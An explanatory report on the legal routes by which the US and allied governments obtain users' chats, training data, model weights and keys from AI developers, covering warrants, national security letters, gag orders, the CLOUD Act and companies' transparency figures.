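# How governments obtain data, code and models from their own AI developers

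## What can a government want from its own AI companies, and how can it get it?

Companies that build large AI systems hold the systems and records of what people type into them, and governments have uses for both. The government best placed to get them is that of the developer's home country, whose courts and police have direct power over the company, its staff and its premises. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that country is the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia also matter because officials there can order a company to build a means of access and forbid it to disclose this.

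Lawmakers wrote almost none of these powers with AI in mind. Telephone companies and email providers have answered wiretap orders and warrants for decades, and police now send similar demands to AI developers. The US Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, dates from 1950. These older rules are fairly well suited to chat records but poorly suited to models.

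### What a developer holds

Requests for chat records come closest to ordinary police work. Anthropic collects names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment details, as well as what users type and the system's answers, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Lawyers divide such records into content and non-content data. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI counts the text and files that go into or come out of its services as content, and names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history as non-content. Connection data, such as the internet address someone logged in from, is also non-content.

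Non-content data can identify an account's user, while content can also show what that person asked, planned or confessed. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that the more a model can remember, the more complete the company's log of a user's life becomes. Investigators therefore have to show more to get content. OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena (a written demand that often needs no judge) from US agencies for non-content data, but requires a search warrant or its equivalent for content. A judge issues a warrant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Microsoft makes the same distinction.

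Training data is the material a model learns from. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists datasets the company buys or obtains from others, data it generates itself, chats that users sent in as feedback or opted to share, and chats flagged for breaking the rules. Some of this material happens to contain names and other personal details. A government with a copy could search it for particular people or study what the model had learned from.

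The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and for most purposes they are the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from a finished model cost less than half a US cent. A state that has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. It also needs the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights. It can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

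Source code and research know-how take longer to become useful than model weights, but they stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that a stolen weight file gives its holder one working model at once, whereas a training method can improve every later model if the holder has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Source code can also show an intruder where a service has flaws.

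Keys are small files, but a state could do a lot with them. A state that had copied scrambled data could use the encryption key to read it without going back to the company. A company uses a software-signing key to mark updates as its own, so a state with that key could send out altered software that users' devices would accept as genuine.

A government may also want a developer to change what it runs, for example by retraining a model, loosening its safeguards, cutting off a group of users or starting to record one user's chats. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have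 been making: the same model without the contractual limits, or a model retrained to drop its refusals.

### Five routes

A state can go after these assets in five ways.

- A demand for what exists: an official serves the company with a subpoena, warrant, court order or directive for material it already has. A gag order, which is a legal ban on telling anyone about the demand, often comes with it.
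- A compelled capability: the state orders the company to build or keep a means of access, whether or not it wants anyone's data that day.
- Voluntary help given in secret: officials ask, and the company agrees without an order.
- Access through contracts and ownership rules: the state becomes a customer with its own terms, or sets conditions on who may own, run or work for the company.
- Covert collection: an agency takes the material without the company's knowledge.

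A government gains more by making a company build a means of access than by demanding data the company already holds. A warrant for one account yields that account's data once, while a means of access stays in place and can reach every user whose data passes through it. Google's experience with geofence warrants, which cover every phone that was near a place at a given time, shows the limits of a power to demand only existing data. Pfefferkorn recounts that these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. A government with the power to compel capabilities could try to forbid such a change.

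It can be hard to tell a government's request from an order. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence. Later that month, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that request itself, but when a company says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted voluntarily or under instruction. Companies can also influence the government. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier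 and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls in May stopped an executive order for which the White House had already invited company leaders to a signing ceremony.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats outright seizure as the most extreme in a range of controls. It argues that the useful questions are who has custody of a model, who can access it and who has the final say over its release.

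### Why the home state is unlike a foreign intruder

The US government can demand what it wants from an American developer by letter, while a foreign spy service has to break in, bribe someone or trick them. If the company refuses, the government can fine it and, under some laws, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), prosecute it. The government can also order staff to keep silent and send agents to enter the company's premises with a warrant.

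A government order can take effect within hours, as one did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21pm on 12 June. The directive ordered it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied the same day. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm commentary, explains that the company could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched both models off worldwide. The commentary calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported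 that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. On 26 June the government partly restored access to Mythos, citing "significant progress" on risks that, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, it did not specify.

The government took no data or weights in that episode, so it is strong evidence of leverage but not of collection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the "voluntary" previews and the directive as signs of one shift towards treating access to models as a security matter.

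The usual security measures also work less well against a developer's own government. RAND catalogued 38 methods of stealing model weights, from guessing passwords to planting job candidates, and in most of its analysis of state attackers it assumes a foreign nation acting by stealth. It warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A company can call the police about a foreign intruder and use background checks to help keep out foreign agents, but neither does much good when the intruder works for the same government as the police.

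Unlike a foreign thief, the home state faces restraint from its own courts. Anthropic has sued over the government's decision to label it a national security threat, and a federal judge is hearing the case. A company under a gag order can often sue too, though the public may learn little about it.

### The case for these powers and the case against

Supporters of such demands point first to serious crime. AT&T's *Transparency Report* says the demands it receives under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States, serve investigations into matters such as international terrorism and espionage. People also commit serious offences through AI services. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. If investigators could never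 obtain a suspect's chats, suspects could safely plan crimes on these services. Secrecy matters because a suspect who hears of a warrant can destroy evidence or flee. Supporters can also argue that a written demand leaves a record that a judge can review, while a hacking operation may not.

Opponents reply that the safeguards have not kept pace. In a June 2026 brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, the American Civil Liberties Union and others argued that US privacy laws "lag decades behind the technology" (MLex, *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label*, 2026). A person who never learns of a demand cannot contest it. One demand can also cover many people. AT&T received fewer than 500 FISA demands for content in the first half of 2025, targeting between 15,000 and 15,999 "selectors", or identifiers such as phone numbers. Another government may also exploit a weakness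 built for the first. After Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, US officials advised the public to switch to encrypted messaging (The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority*), although such encryption also keeps out the officials' own investigators.

The known volume of government demands on AI developers is small but rising. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the next six months, while its non-content requests rose from 224 to 620. Anthropic received two content requests and 20 non-content requests in the second half of 2025. National security demands are reported only in broad bands, 0–249 for OpenAI in that half-year and 0–99 for Anthropic in all of 2024. These figures don't show how many crimes the data helped to solve, so they cannot settle the argument over such demands.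 Much of that argument is about who must approve a demand, how many people it may cover, and how long it may stay secret.

### One user's chats, then the model

Suppose a US agency wants the chat history of a man in Nairobi who uses an American chatbot, and later wants the weights of the chatbot's model.

A government that wants users' chats can usually get them by demanding records the company already has. Investigators can ask the company to preserve an account for 90 days while they prepare the legal paperwork. In a criminal case, they then obtain a warrant, as federal agents have done for a ChatGPT user and for a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok. In an intelligence case, the FBI can get limited identifying details with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. To get the conversations themselves, the government can use FISA, which includes Section 702 for collecting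 the communications of foreigners abroad. OpenAI has a web portal for official requests, and it disclosed data in 62 of 75 content requests in late 2025.

There is no such routine for obtaining a model's weights. A criminal warrant is for evidence, and a commercial model will seldom be evidence of its user's crime. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the likeliest instrument, but Rozenshtein finds its broader powers largely untested. By default, its regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a developer that sells a model's answers but not its weights could try that defence. President Biden used the DPA to make developers report on their weights, but not to make them hand the weights over.

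Forcing a company to build a new capability helps a government get chats only if the company deletes them quickly or cannot read them. A company may change how long it keeps data for reasons unrelated to policing. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data with Fable so that it could study attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, and an agency can ask for that data. The developer can hand over the weights without building anything new, because it already has them in usable form. An agency might want it to build an altered model, but Rozenshtein thinks forced retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product, which makes it harder to defend in court.

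When companies help voluntarily, unlike under compulsion, a government can get model weights more easily than customers' messages. US law generally forbids providers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of a customer's messages, with exceptions such as danger to life. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. A company owns its model weights, and no comparable privacy law protects them, so its managers could agree to share them quietly with an agency.

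Contracts give a government little access to chats, because an agency that buys a chatbot service gets its own employees' conversations and not those of the man in Nairobi. But a contract may be the most practical way to get the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. A model can't run on a machine unless its weights are loaded there, so the weights were presumably on government hardware. It is unclear from the announcement whether anyone at the laboratory could copy or alter them.

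The remaining option is covert collection. An agency could intercept the Nairobi user's traffic or hack his phone, and US law restricts spying on foreigners abroad far less than spying on Americans. Weights are harder to steal because a frontier model's files run to terabytes and a watchful company may notice that much data leaving, though an insider or a hidden tap could still take them. Several of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a publicised theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

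## When can US police and prosecutors read what people type into an AI system?

In an ordinary criminal case, US investigators who want a person's chats from an AI company ask a judge for a search warrant. The main rules are in the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, when few people had email. Courts have not settled whether that law covers chatbots, or whether the Constitution would require a warrant without it. Police and the largest companies mostly act as if both are true.

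Police can sometimes read a person's AI chats without going through the AI company. A 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, describes a vandalism case in which a suspect agreed to a search of a phone and gave officers the passcode. The officers found that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. The Stored Communications Act does not apply to such a search because it governs only what a company discloses.

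### Subpoena, court order or warrant

Congress wrote the Act to fill a gap in the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional right to privacy in his bank's records, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information. Three years later it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this "third-party doctrine", the government could argue that it needed no warrant for anything people stored with a computer company.

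The Act is the law that stops providers from volunteering customers' messages, and it lists what an investigator must produce to get each kind of record. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*, outlines the scheme together with the separate rules for wiretaps:

- A subpoena is enough for basic subscriber details, such as a name, address, internet address and login history.
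- Other non-content records, such as fuller activity logs, need a court order. The government must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an investigation, which is easier than meeting the standard for a warrant.
- Stored content needs a warrant, and the standard a judge applies is called probable cause.
- To intercept messages as someone sends them, investigators need a wiretap order from a federal district judge. This is the hardest of the four to get.

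The Act's wording protects content less than current practice does. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) points out that on some readings investigators need no warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. Pell and Salgado are both former federal prosecutors, and Salgado handled police demands at Google for 13 years. They want Congress to replace these exceptions with a single warrant rule. They also want courts to be able to exclude evidence obtained in breach of the Act, which the Act does not now provide for.

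Technology companies have closed most of this gap by insisting on a warrant for content, which became standard after a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution protects stored emails. xAI is less clear than OpenAI on this point. Pfefferkorn quotes xAI's policy as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

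The Act covers two kinds of provider, and a company can be both. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages, as an email provider does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as a cloud storage company does. Beyond ordinary policing, these categories also help to determine who falls under Section 702 and the rules on data held abroad (Pervaiz, 2026).

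Pell and Salgado argue that a prompt sent to an AI service for processing is the content of a communication, even though no other person is involved. They say Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to include data that users upload for their own purposes. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end. Some courts have counted search queries and web form entries as content. She argues that a model's answer is also content, since it conveys the substance of the exchange.

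The Act's content rules for remote computing services apply only where the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer, and has no permission to look at it in order to provide other services. A company that trains its models on users' chats may not meet that condition. It could still qualify as an electronic communication service, but a prosecutor could use the training to argue that the chats fall outside the content rules. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) reported the view of one of its partners, a former US attorney, that police could also cite training on chats as a reason to deny users any constitutional right to privacy in them.

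So far federal agents have not argued the point. An agent who applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025 cited the Act's sections on both kinds of provider without choosing between them. Pfefferkorn reads this as a concession that the Act applies to AI companies, but she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant template.

### The warrants to OpenAI and xAI

The OpenAI warrant came from a long investigation into websites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with the sites' administrator, whose name investigators did not know. The administrator said he used ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts and some of the answers. The prompts had nothing to do with the crimes. In one, according to the Congressional Research Service, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

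The agents used the prompts to specify an account. Their warrant required OpenAI to find the user who entered the Sherlock Holmes prompt on about 18 April 2025, and to hand over the user's names, login credentials, internet addresses and session history for that month. It also covered other conversations on the account, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), which cites the original Forbes report. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. Investigators have since arrested a suspect. Forbes called this the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, though earlier ones may be under seal.

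The FBI's warrant for Grok prompts was more conventional, because agents already had a suspect. They were investigating a man for stalking and for making false emergency reports that sent police to a couple's home. They searched the man's home, he told them in an interview that he used AI, and they found Grok in the browser history of a laptop they had seized. In January 2026 they obtained a warrant for his Grok conversations. Court Watch, a newsletter on court records, reported from the FBI's affidavit that the data the FBI received included prompts used to generate about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled one of the victims. The warrant is sealed, so it is unclear whether the FBI relied on the Stored Communications Act.

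In both cases, federal agents asked a judge for access to content instead of trying to subpoena it, but two cases are weak evidence of a settled practice.

### Searching everyone's prompts

Most warrants are for a suspect's records. A "reverse" warrant requires a company to find the people whose records match a clue, such as a place or a search phrase. The Maine court's warrant to OpenAI was partly a reverse warrant, since the agents did not know whose account they wanted. But they were looking for one person, about whom they had plenty of evidence. Their affidavit reproduced five pages of ChatGPT's answers, which made it very unlikely that a second account would match.

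A vaguer clue would match many innocent people. In Pfefferkorn's example, a warrant for everyone who searched for the address of a building that later burned down might include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier. Google already receives such warrants for its search engine. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that Google's staff turn the warrant into a query, run it against billions of search records, and give police the matches without names. Police then pick the users they want identified, sometimes with a second warrant. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a similar one.

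The closest guidance from the Supreme Court concerns location data. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The officers chose nine to examine more closely, then had Google name three of those, including Okello Chatrie.

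In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by choosing to turn on Google's location service. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected this argument. She wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves some such choice, and that they do not lose their privacy by using a phone in ordinary ways. She compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

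That reasoning seems to cover chats with an AI system, which can be at least as revealing as a calendar or a photograph. But the ruling is only about phone location, as the legal publisher Best Lawyers cautions. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Google search history. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered such records, but predicted the Court might eventually require warrants for every kind of digital surveillance. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the majority's result by treating the location records as Chatrie's property, partly because Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. Chatbot users who can delete their chats could make a similar claim.

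Before *Chatrie*, several judges had taken a narrower view of privacy online. In Pennsylvania, the lead opinion in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* found no expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, because people could use a library or the telephone instead. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge ordered the company to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, he reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest in the logs than in wiretapped calls because they had disclosed the contents voluntarily. Neither case involved a police demand for AI chats, and *Chatrie* has weakened the voluntary disclosure argument that both relied on.

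Even if reading prompts is a search, a warrant might make it lawful. The justices left that question to a lower court, which must decide whether the Virginia warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each step. Other courts disagree about reverse warrants. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a location warrant was invalid because it required Google to search 592 million accounts with no particular suspect in mind. The Colorado Supreme Court had taken the opposite approach in 2023, when it held that the size of the database mattered little if the search terms were narrow. That case involved a search-phrase warrant in a fatal arson investigation. For a chatbot, the federal court's approach could rule out almost any search across all users, while Colorado's would allow one for a sufficiently distinctive prompt.

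Prosecutors may be able to use evidence even if the search was unlawful. Under the "good faith" exception, a court can admit it if officers reasonably relied on a judge's warrant. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment and admitted the evidence anyway.

Much therefore depends on the companies. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the Virginia officers had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. OpenAI's published request policy (2025) requires police to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A strict reading would rule out a search for everyone who typed a certain phrase, but OpenAI accepted a description based on a prompt in the Maine case. It has not shown publicly how it would respond to a broader demand.

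### How often companies hand over data

The table draws on OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025, its report for late 2024, the newer totals on its transparency page, and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*. Figures in parentheses count the requests that led the company to disclose data.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
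| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content grew elevenfold in 18 months. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 83% of these requests, but in only 65% of non-content requests. The difference may be because a judge has already reviewed a warrant, while a subpoena may not have been checked by anyone outside the agency. Anthropic's numbers are too small to compare. Anthropic says it rejects overly broad or legally defective requests, and tells users about requests unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. It also asks agencies that want a business customer's data to go to that customer first.

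OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to the 62 content requests it answered in late 2025, so most requests must have concerned a single user. This does not rule out searches across all users' prompts, because the total counts only the accounts disclosed. A search of every chat on the service that produced one match would add one to the total. The table also leaves out national security demands.

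### Data stored abroad and requests from Britain

An American company cannot avoid a US warrant for chats by storing them in another country. Microsoft once persuaded a federal appeals court that a warrant did not reach emails it stored in Ireland. While the case was before the Supreme Court in 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand that would force it to break another country's law, but the Act's own procedure for this protects only certain foreign users, and only where that country has an agreement with the United States.

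The Act also created a faster way for foreign police to get chats from US companies. Normally, their government must ask the Justice Department, which takes the request to a US judge, who applies the American standard of probable cause. A government with a CLOUD Act agreement can send its order straight to the company. As of April 2026, only the United Kingdom and Australia had such agreements, according to Pfefferkorn.

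The US-UK agreement took effect in October 2022. British authorities obtain an order under British law, the Home Office certifies that it meets the agreement's terms, and the company receives it without review by a US judge. The agreement lifts the US ban on disclosure, but any legal duty to comply comes from British law. Orders must concern serious crime, which includes terrorism, and must identify a specific person, account or device. British authorities may not use the agreement to target anyone in the United States, or US citizens and permanent residents anywhere. US authorities can send their own orders to British companies but may not target people in the United Kingdom. The CLOUD Act provides for live interception under such agreements, for a limited period and where less intrusive methods would not work, although Pfefferkorn's lecture slides list wiretaps as excluded.

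A British detective investigating the man in Nairobi could therefore send an order directly to the chatbot's American developer, while Kenyan police would have to go through the US Justice Department. Either might receive only encrypted data if the developer did not hold the keys. A CLOUD Act agreement cannot require providers to be able to decrypt the data they store, so a government that wants them to have that ability must require it under its own law.

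## What is a national security letter, and what may its recipient say?

The FBI can use a national security letter (NSL) to identify a chatbot user without a judge's approval, but not to read the user's chats. The letter usually comes with a gag order, and the public gets only rough figures on how many letters each company receives.

### From signature to reply

The power comes from the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* (section 2709). If agents suspect that the man in Nairobi passes messages for a foreign spy service and want his name, the FBI director can sign the letter or delegate the signing. The director can delegate only to headquarters officials at or above the rank of deputy assistant director, or to the special agents who run field offices. The signer must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation to protect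 against international terrorism or spying. An investigation of an American may not rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or worship.

Relevance is a low standard, so agents can ask about people they do not suspect of anything, such as a suspect's acquaintances. Before 2001 the FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign agent or, for basic subscriber details, had been in contact with one or with a terrorist. Congress dropped that test in the USA PATRIOT Act, after the attacks of 11 September. Since 2015 Congress has required each request to identify a specific person, entity, telephone number or account. The FBI therefore could not use an NSL to ask for everyone who typed a certain prompt, as police might try to do with a reverse warrant.

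A company that objects can ask a federal court to cancel or narrow the demand. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information* (section 3511), the court may do so if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". If the company refuses, the attorney general has to ask a court for an order, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order.

An AI developer might also argue that the FBI has no power to send it these letters. Section 2709 applies to providers of wire or electronic communication services but does not mention remote computing services, and a chatbot might count only as a remote computing service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes this argument in its public reports.

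### The dispute over email and browsing records

Section 2709 describes what the FBI can get in two places, and the descriptions differ. The part authorizing FBI requests lists a customer's name, address, length of service and "toll billing records", meaning logs of calls. The part requiring companies to comply also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", a term Congress did not define. It could cover who emailed whom and when, and which websites a person visited. For a chatbot, it might cover the time of every session and the internet address it came from.

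The FBI relied on the broader phrase. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind federal agencies, concluded that the shorter list was exhaustive, though it allowed that some electronic records might be close enough to telephone bills to count. Some companies then began refusing to provide anything beyond the list, but the FBI kept asking. Years after the opinion, it requested transactional records in two letters that Twitter published in 2017, after the government lifted their gags.

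James Comey, then the FBI director, told Congress that the mismatch was essentially a typing error and asked for a correction. In 2016, a Senate amendment to add email and browsing records fell just short of the 60 votes it needed, and section 2709 still does not list them. A company that gets a broad request today can therefore send the name, address and length of service and withhold the rest. To get more, the FBI would have to persuade a court that the Justice Department's own lawyers had misread the law.

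The FBI may be able to identify a paying customer without the AI company's help. Other statutes let it send NSLs to banks for financial records and to credit agencies for credit reports, so it could trace a subscription's card payment to the customer.

### How many letters the FBI sends

The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, 18% fewer than the 10,854 it issued in 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The count had been close to 11,000 in both earlier years covered by the office's previous report. The 2025 letters contained 29,203 requests, since a letter that lists three email addresses, for example, counts as three requests.

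The Justice Department (2026) breaks down the requests in a letter to Congress. Of these, 7,519 concerned 1,962 Americans (citizens, permanent residents and some organisations), and 14,004 concerned 3,819 foreigners. The other 7,680 were only for subscriber details and covered 1,690 people, whose nationality the FBI often did not know. The counts of people may be too high, since the FBI can count someone twice if two letters spell the name differently.

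The government filed 254 applications with the FISA Court in 2025 for electronic surveillance or physical searches, about one for every 35 NSLs. The NSL totals cover letters to banks and credit agencies as well as communications companies, and the government does not publish a figure for AI developers.

### How the gag works

An FBI official can impose a gag only by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life or safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still tell its lawyer, the staff it needs to answer the request, and anyone else the FBI approves. The gag then binds those people too. Under a separate statute, someone who knowingly breaks the gag to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

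A company can contest the gag without filing a lawsuit by notifying the government that it wants a court to review the gag. The government then has 30 days to apply for a court order, and the company must stay silent in the meantime. The judge must approve the gag if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. The judge can read secret government evidence without showing it to the company.

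Section 2709 sets no end date for the gag. Under procedures the attorney general adopted in November 2015, the FBI reconsiders a gag three years after the full investigation began and again when the investigation closes. It must lift the gag unless one of the four harms is still a risk. If the FBI keeps the gag after the closing review, the procedures require no further review, and the gag can continue indefinitely unless the company goes to court. A draft rewrite of the law published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF 2019), would have limited the initial gag to 30 days.

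Other national security demands have their own secrecy rules, which a company can contest in the FISA Court. In ordinary criminal cases, a judge issues the gag order under the Stored Communications Act. Microsoft sued over these orders in 2016, saying it had received nearly 2,600 in 18 months and that more than two-thirds had no end date. It dropped the suit after the Justice Department told prosecutors to seek gag orders of a year or less in most cases.

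### The court challenges, 2004 to 2017

Nicholas Merrill ran a small internet company in New York. In 2004 he received an NSL with a gag that had no exceptions and no time limit, and he sued under the name John Doe. A district judge ruled for him. After Congress amended the law in 2006, the judge ruled for him again.

In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, kept the power but changed how the gag worked. It relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state film censorship board. Under *Freedman*, a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the restriction is justified. The Second Circuit held that the FBI had to do much the same, and that judges could not treat an official's certification as conclusive. To avoid striking the gag down, it suggested that the FBI tell recipients they could object, and that the government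 go to court if a recipient did. The procedure Congress adopted in 2015 closely follows this suggestion.

The FBI had abandoned its demand for Merrill's records in 2006 but kept the gag. He could not identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010, and he could not publish the full list of records the FBI had wanted until late 2015. Merrill said the list showed that the FBI believed it could get a person's complete browsing history and online purchases with an NSL.

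In California, Judge Susan Illston went further in March 2013. She found that the gag violated the First Amendment because it barred the company from disclosing even that it had received a letter, left it to the company to go to court, and made judges defer too much to the FBI. There was evidence that about 97% of NSLs came with a gag. The Second Circuit had repaired the law by interpretation, but Illston thought the statute's wording ruled that out. She also found that she could not strike down the gag provision and keep the rest of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2014). Her order would have barred the FBI from issuing any more NSLs, but she suspended it while the government appealed.

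Congress changed the law before the appeals court ruled. A review group appointed by President Obama had recommended that a judge approve each NSL in advance. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 instead changed how courts review the gag and banned using NSLs for bulk collection, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. Illston upheld the amended law in 2016, though she found one of the gags unjustified. The government dropped its appeal on that gag, and the phone company CREDO Mobile could then reveal that it was the plaintiff, according to EFF, which represented it. In March 2017, days before the appeals court heard the remaining cases, the Justice Department partly lifted two more gags. This allowed the internet company Cloudflare to say that it had been fighting one of them since 2013.

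The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the gag in July 2017. This ended the line of rulings that Illston began in 2013, but the judges were ruling on a different statute from the one she had struck down. *In re Nat. Sec. Letter* (2022), an amended version of the opinion, reaches the same result.

The judges agreed with the companies that the gag restricts speech because of its content. They therefore applied "strict scrutiny", the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They found that the gag passed. The same court summarised its reasons in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023): the FBI must assess each recipient individually, the four harms are specific, and a company can make the government prove to a judge that the gag is still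 necessary. Cloudflare's *Ninth Circuit Rules on National Security Letter Gag Orders* (2017) describes the earlier ruling as endorsing gags that severely restrict what a company can disclose. That ruling matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit.

### What companies may publish

A company under a gag may publish how many national security demands it receives, but only in broad bands. The U.S. Code offers four formats:

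| Format | What the company counts | First band | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly, bands of 1,000 | NSLs, FISA demands for content and FISA orders for non-content, separately | 0–999 | None for NSLs, 180 days for FISA |
| Half-yearly, bands of 500 | The same three, separately | 0–499 | None for NSLs, 180 days for FISA |
| Half-yearly, bands of 250 | All demands combined | 0–249 | None |
| Yearly, bands of 100 | All demands combined | 0–99 | One year |

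In each format, the company gives a second band for the number of accounts or other identifiers that the demands targeted. The government can also agree to a different format with a particular company.

OpenAI uses the third format. For the second half of 2025 it reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts, so it may have received no national security demands or as many as 249, about four-fifths of the 309 ordinary requests it received in the same period. Readers also can't tell from these figures whether the government obtained names with NSLs or whole conversations under FISA, including through Section 702 directives.

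If the report is accurate, the top of the band means that fewer than 250 OpenAI accounts were subject to these demands in six months. That rules out secret orders for thousands of named accounts, of the kind AT&T's figures show for telephone customers, but not covert collection, which would not appear in the count. Even if OpenAI received 249 demands and all of them were NSLs, they would be under 3% of the letters the FBI sent that year.

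Anthropic uses the fourth format and reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts for all of 2024. The maximum is therefore about eight demands a month, compared with about 41 for OpenAI. These maximums don't show that Anthropic receives fewer, since both companies might have received none, or Anthropic 99 and OpenAI three. The figures also cover different years. The top of Anthropic's band is more than four times the 22 ordinary requests it received in the second half of 2025.

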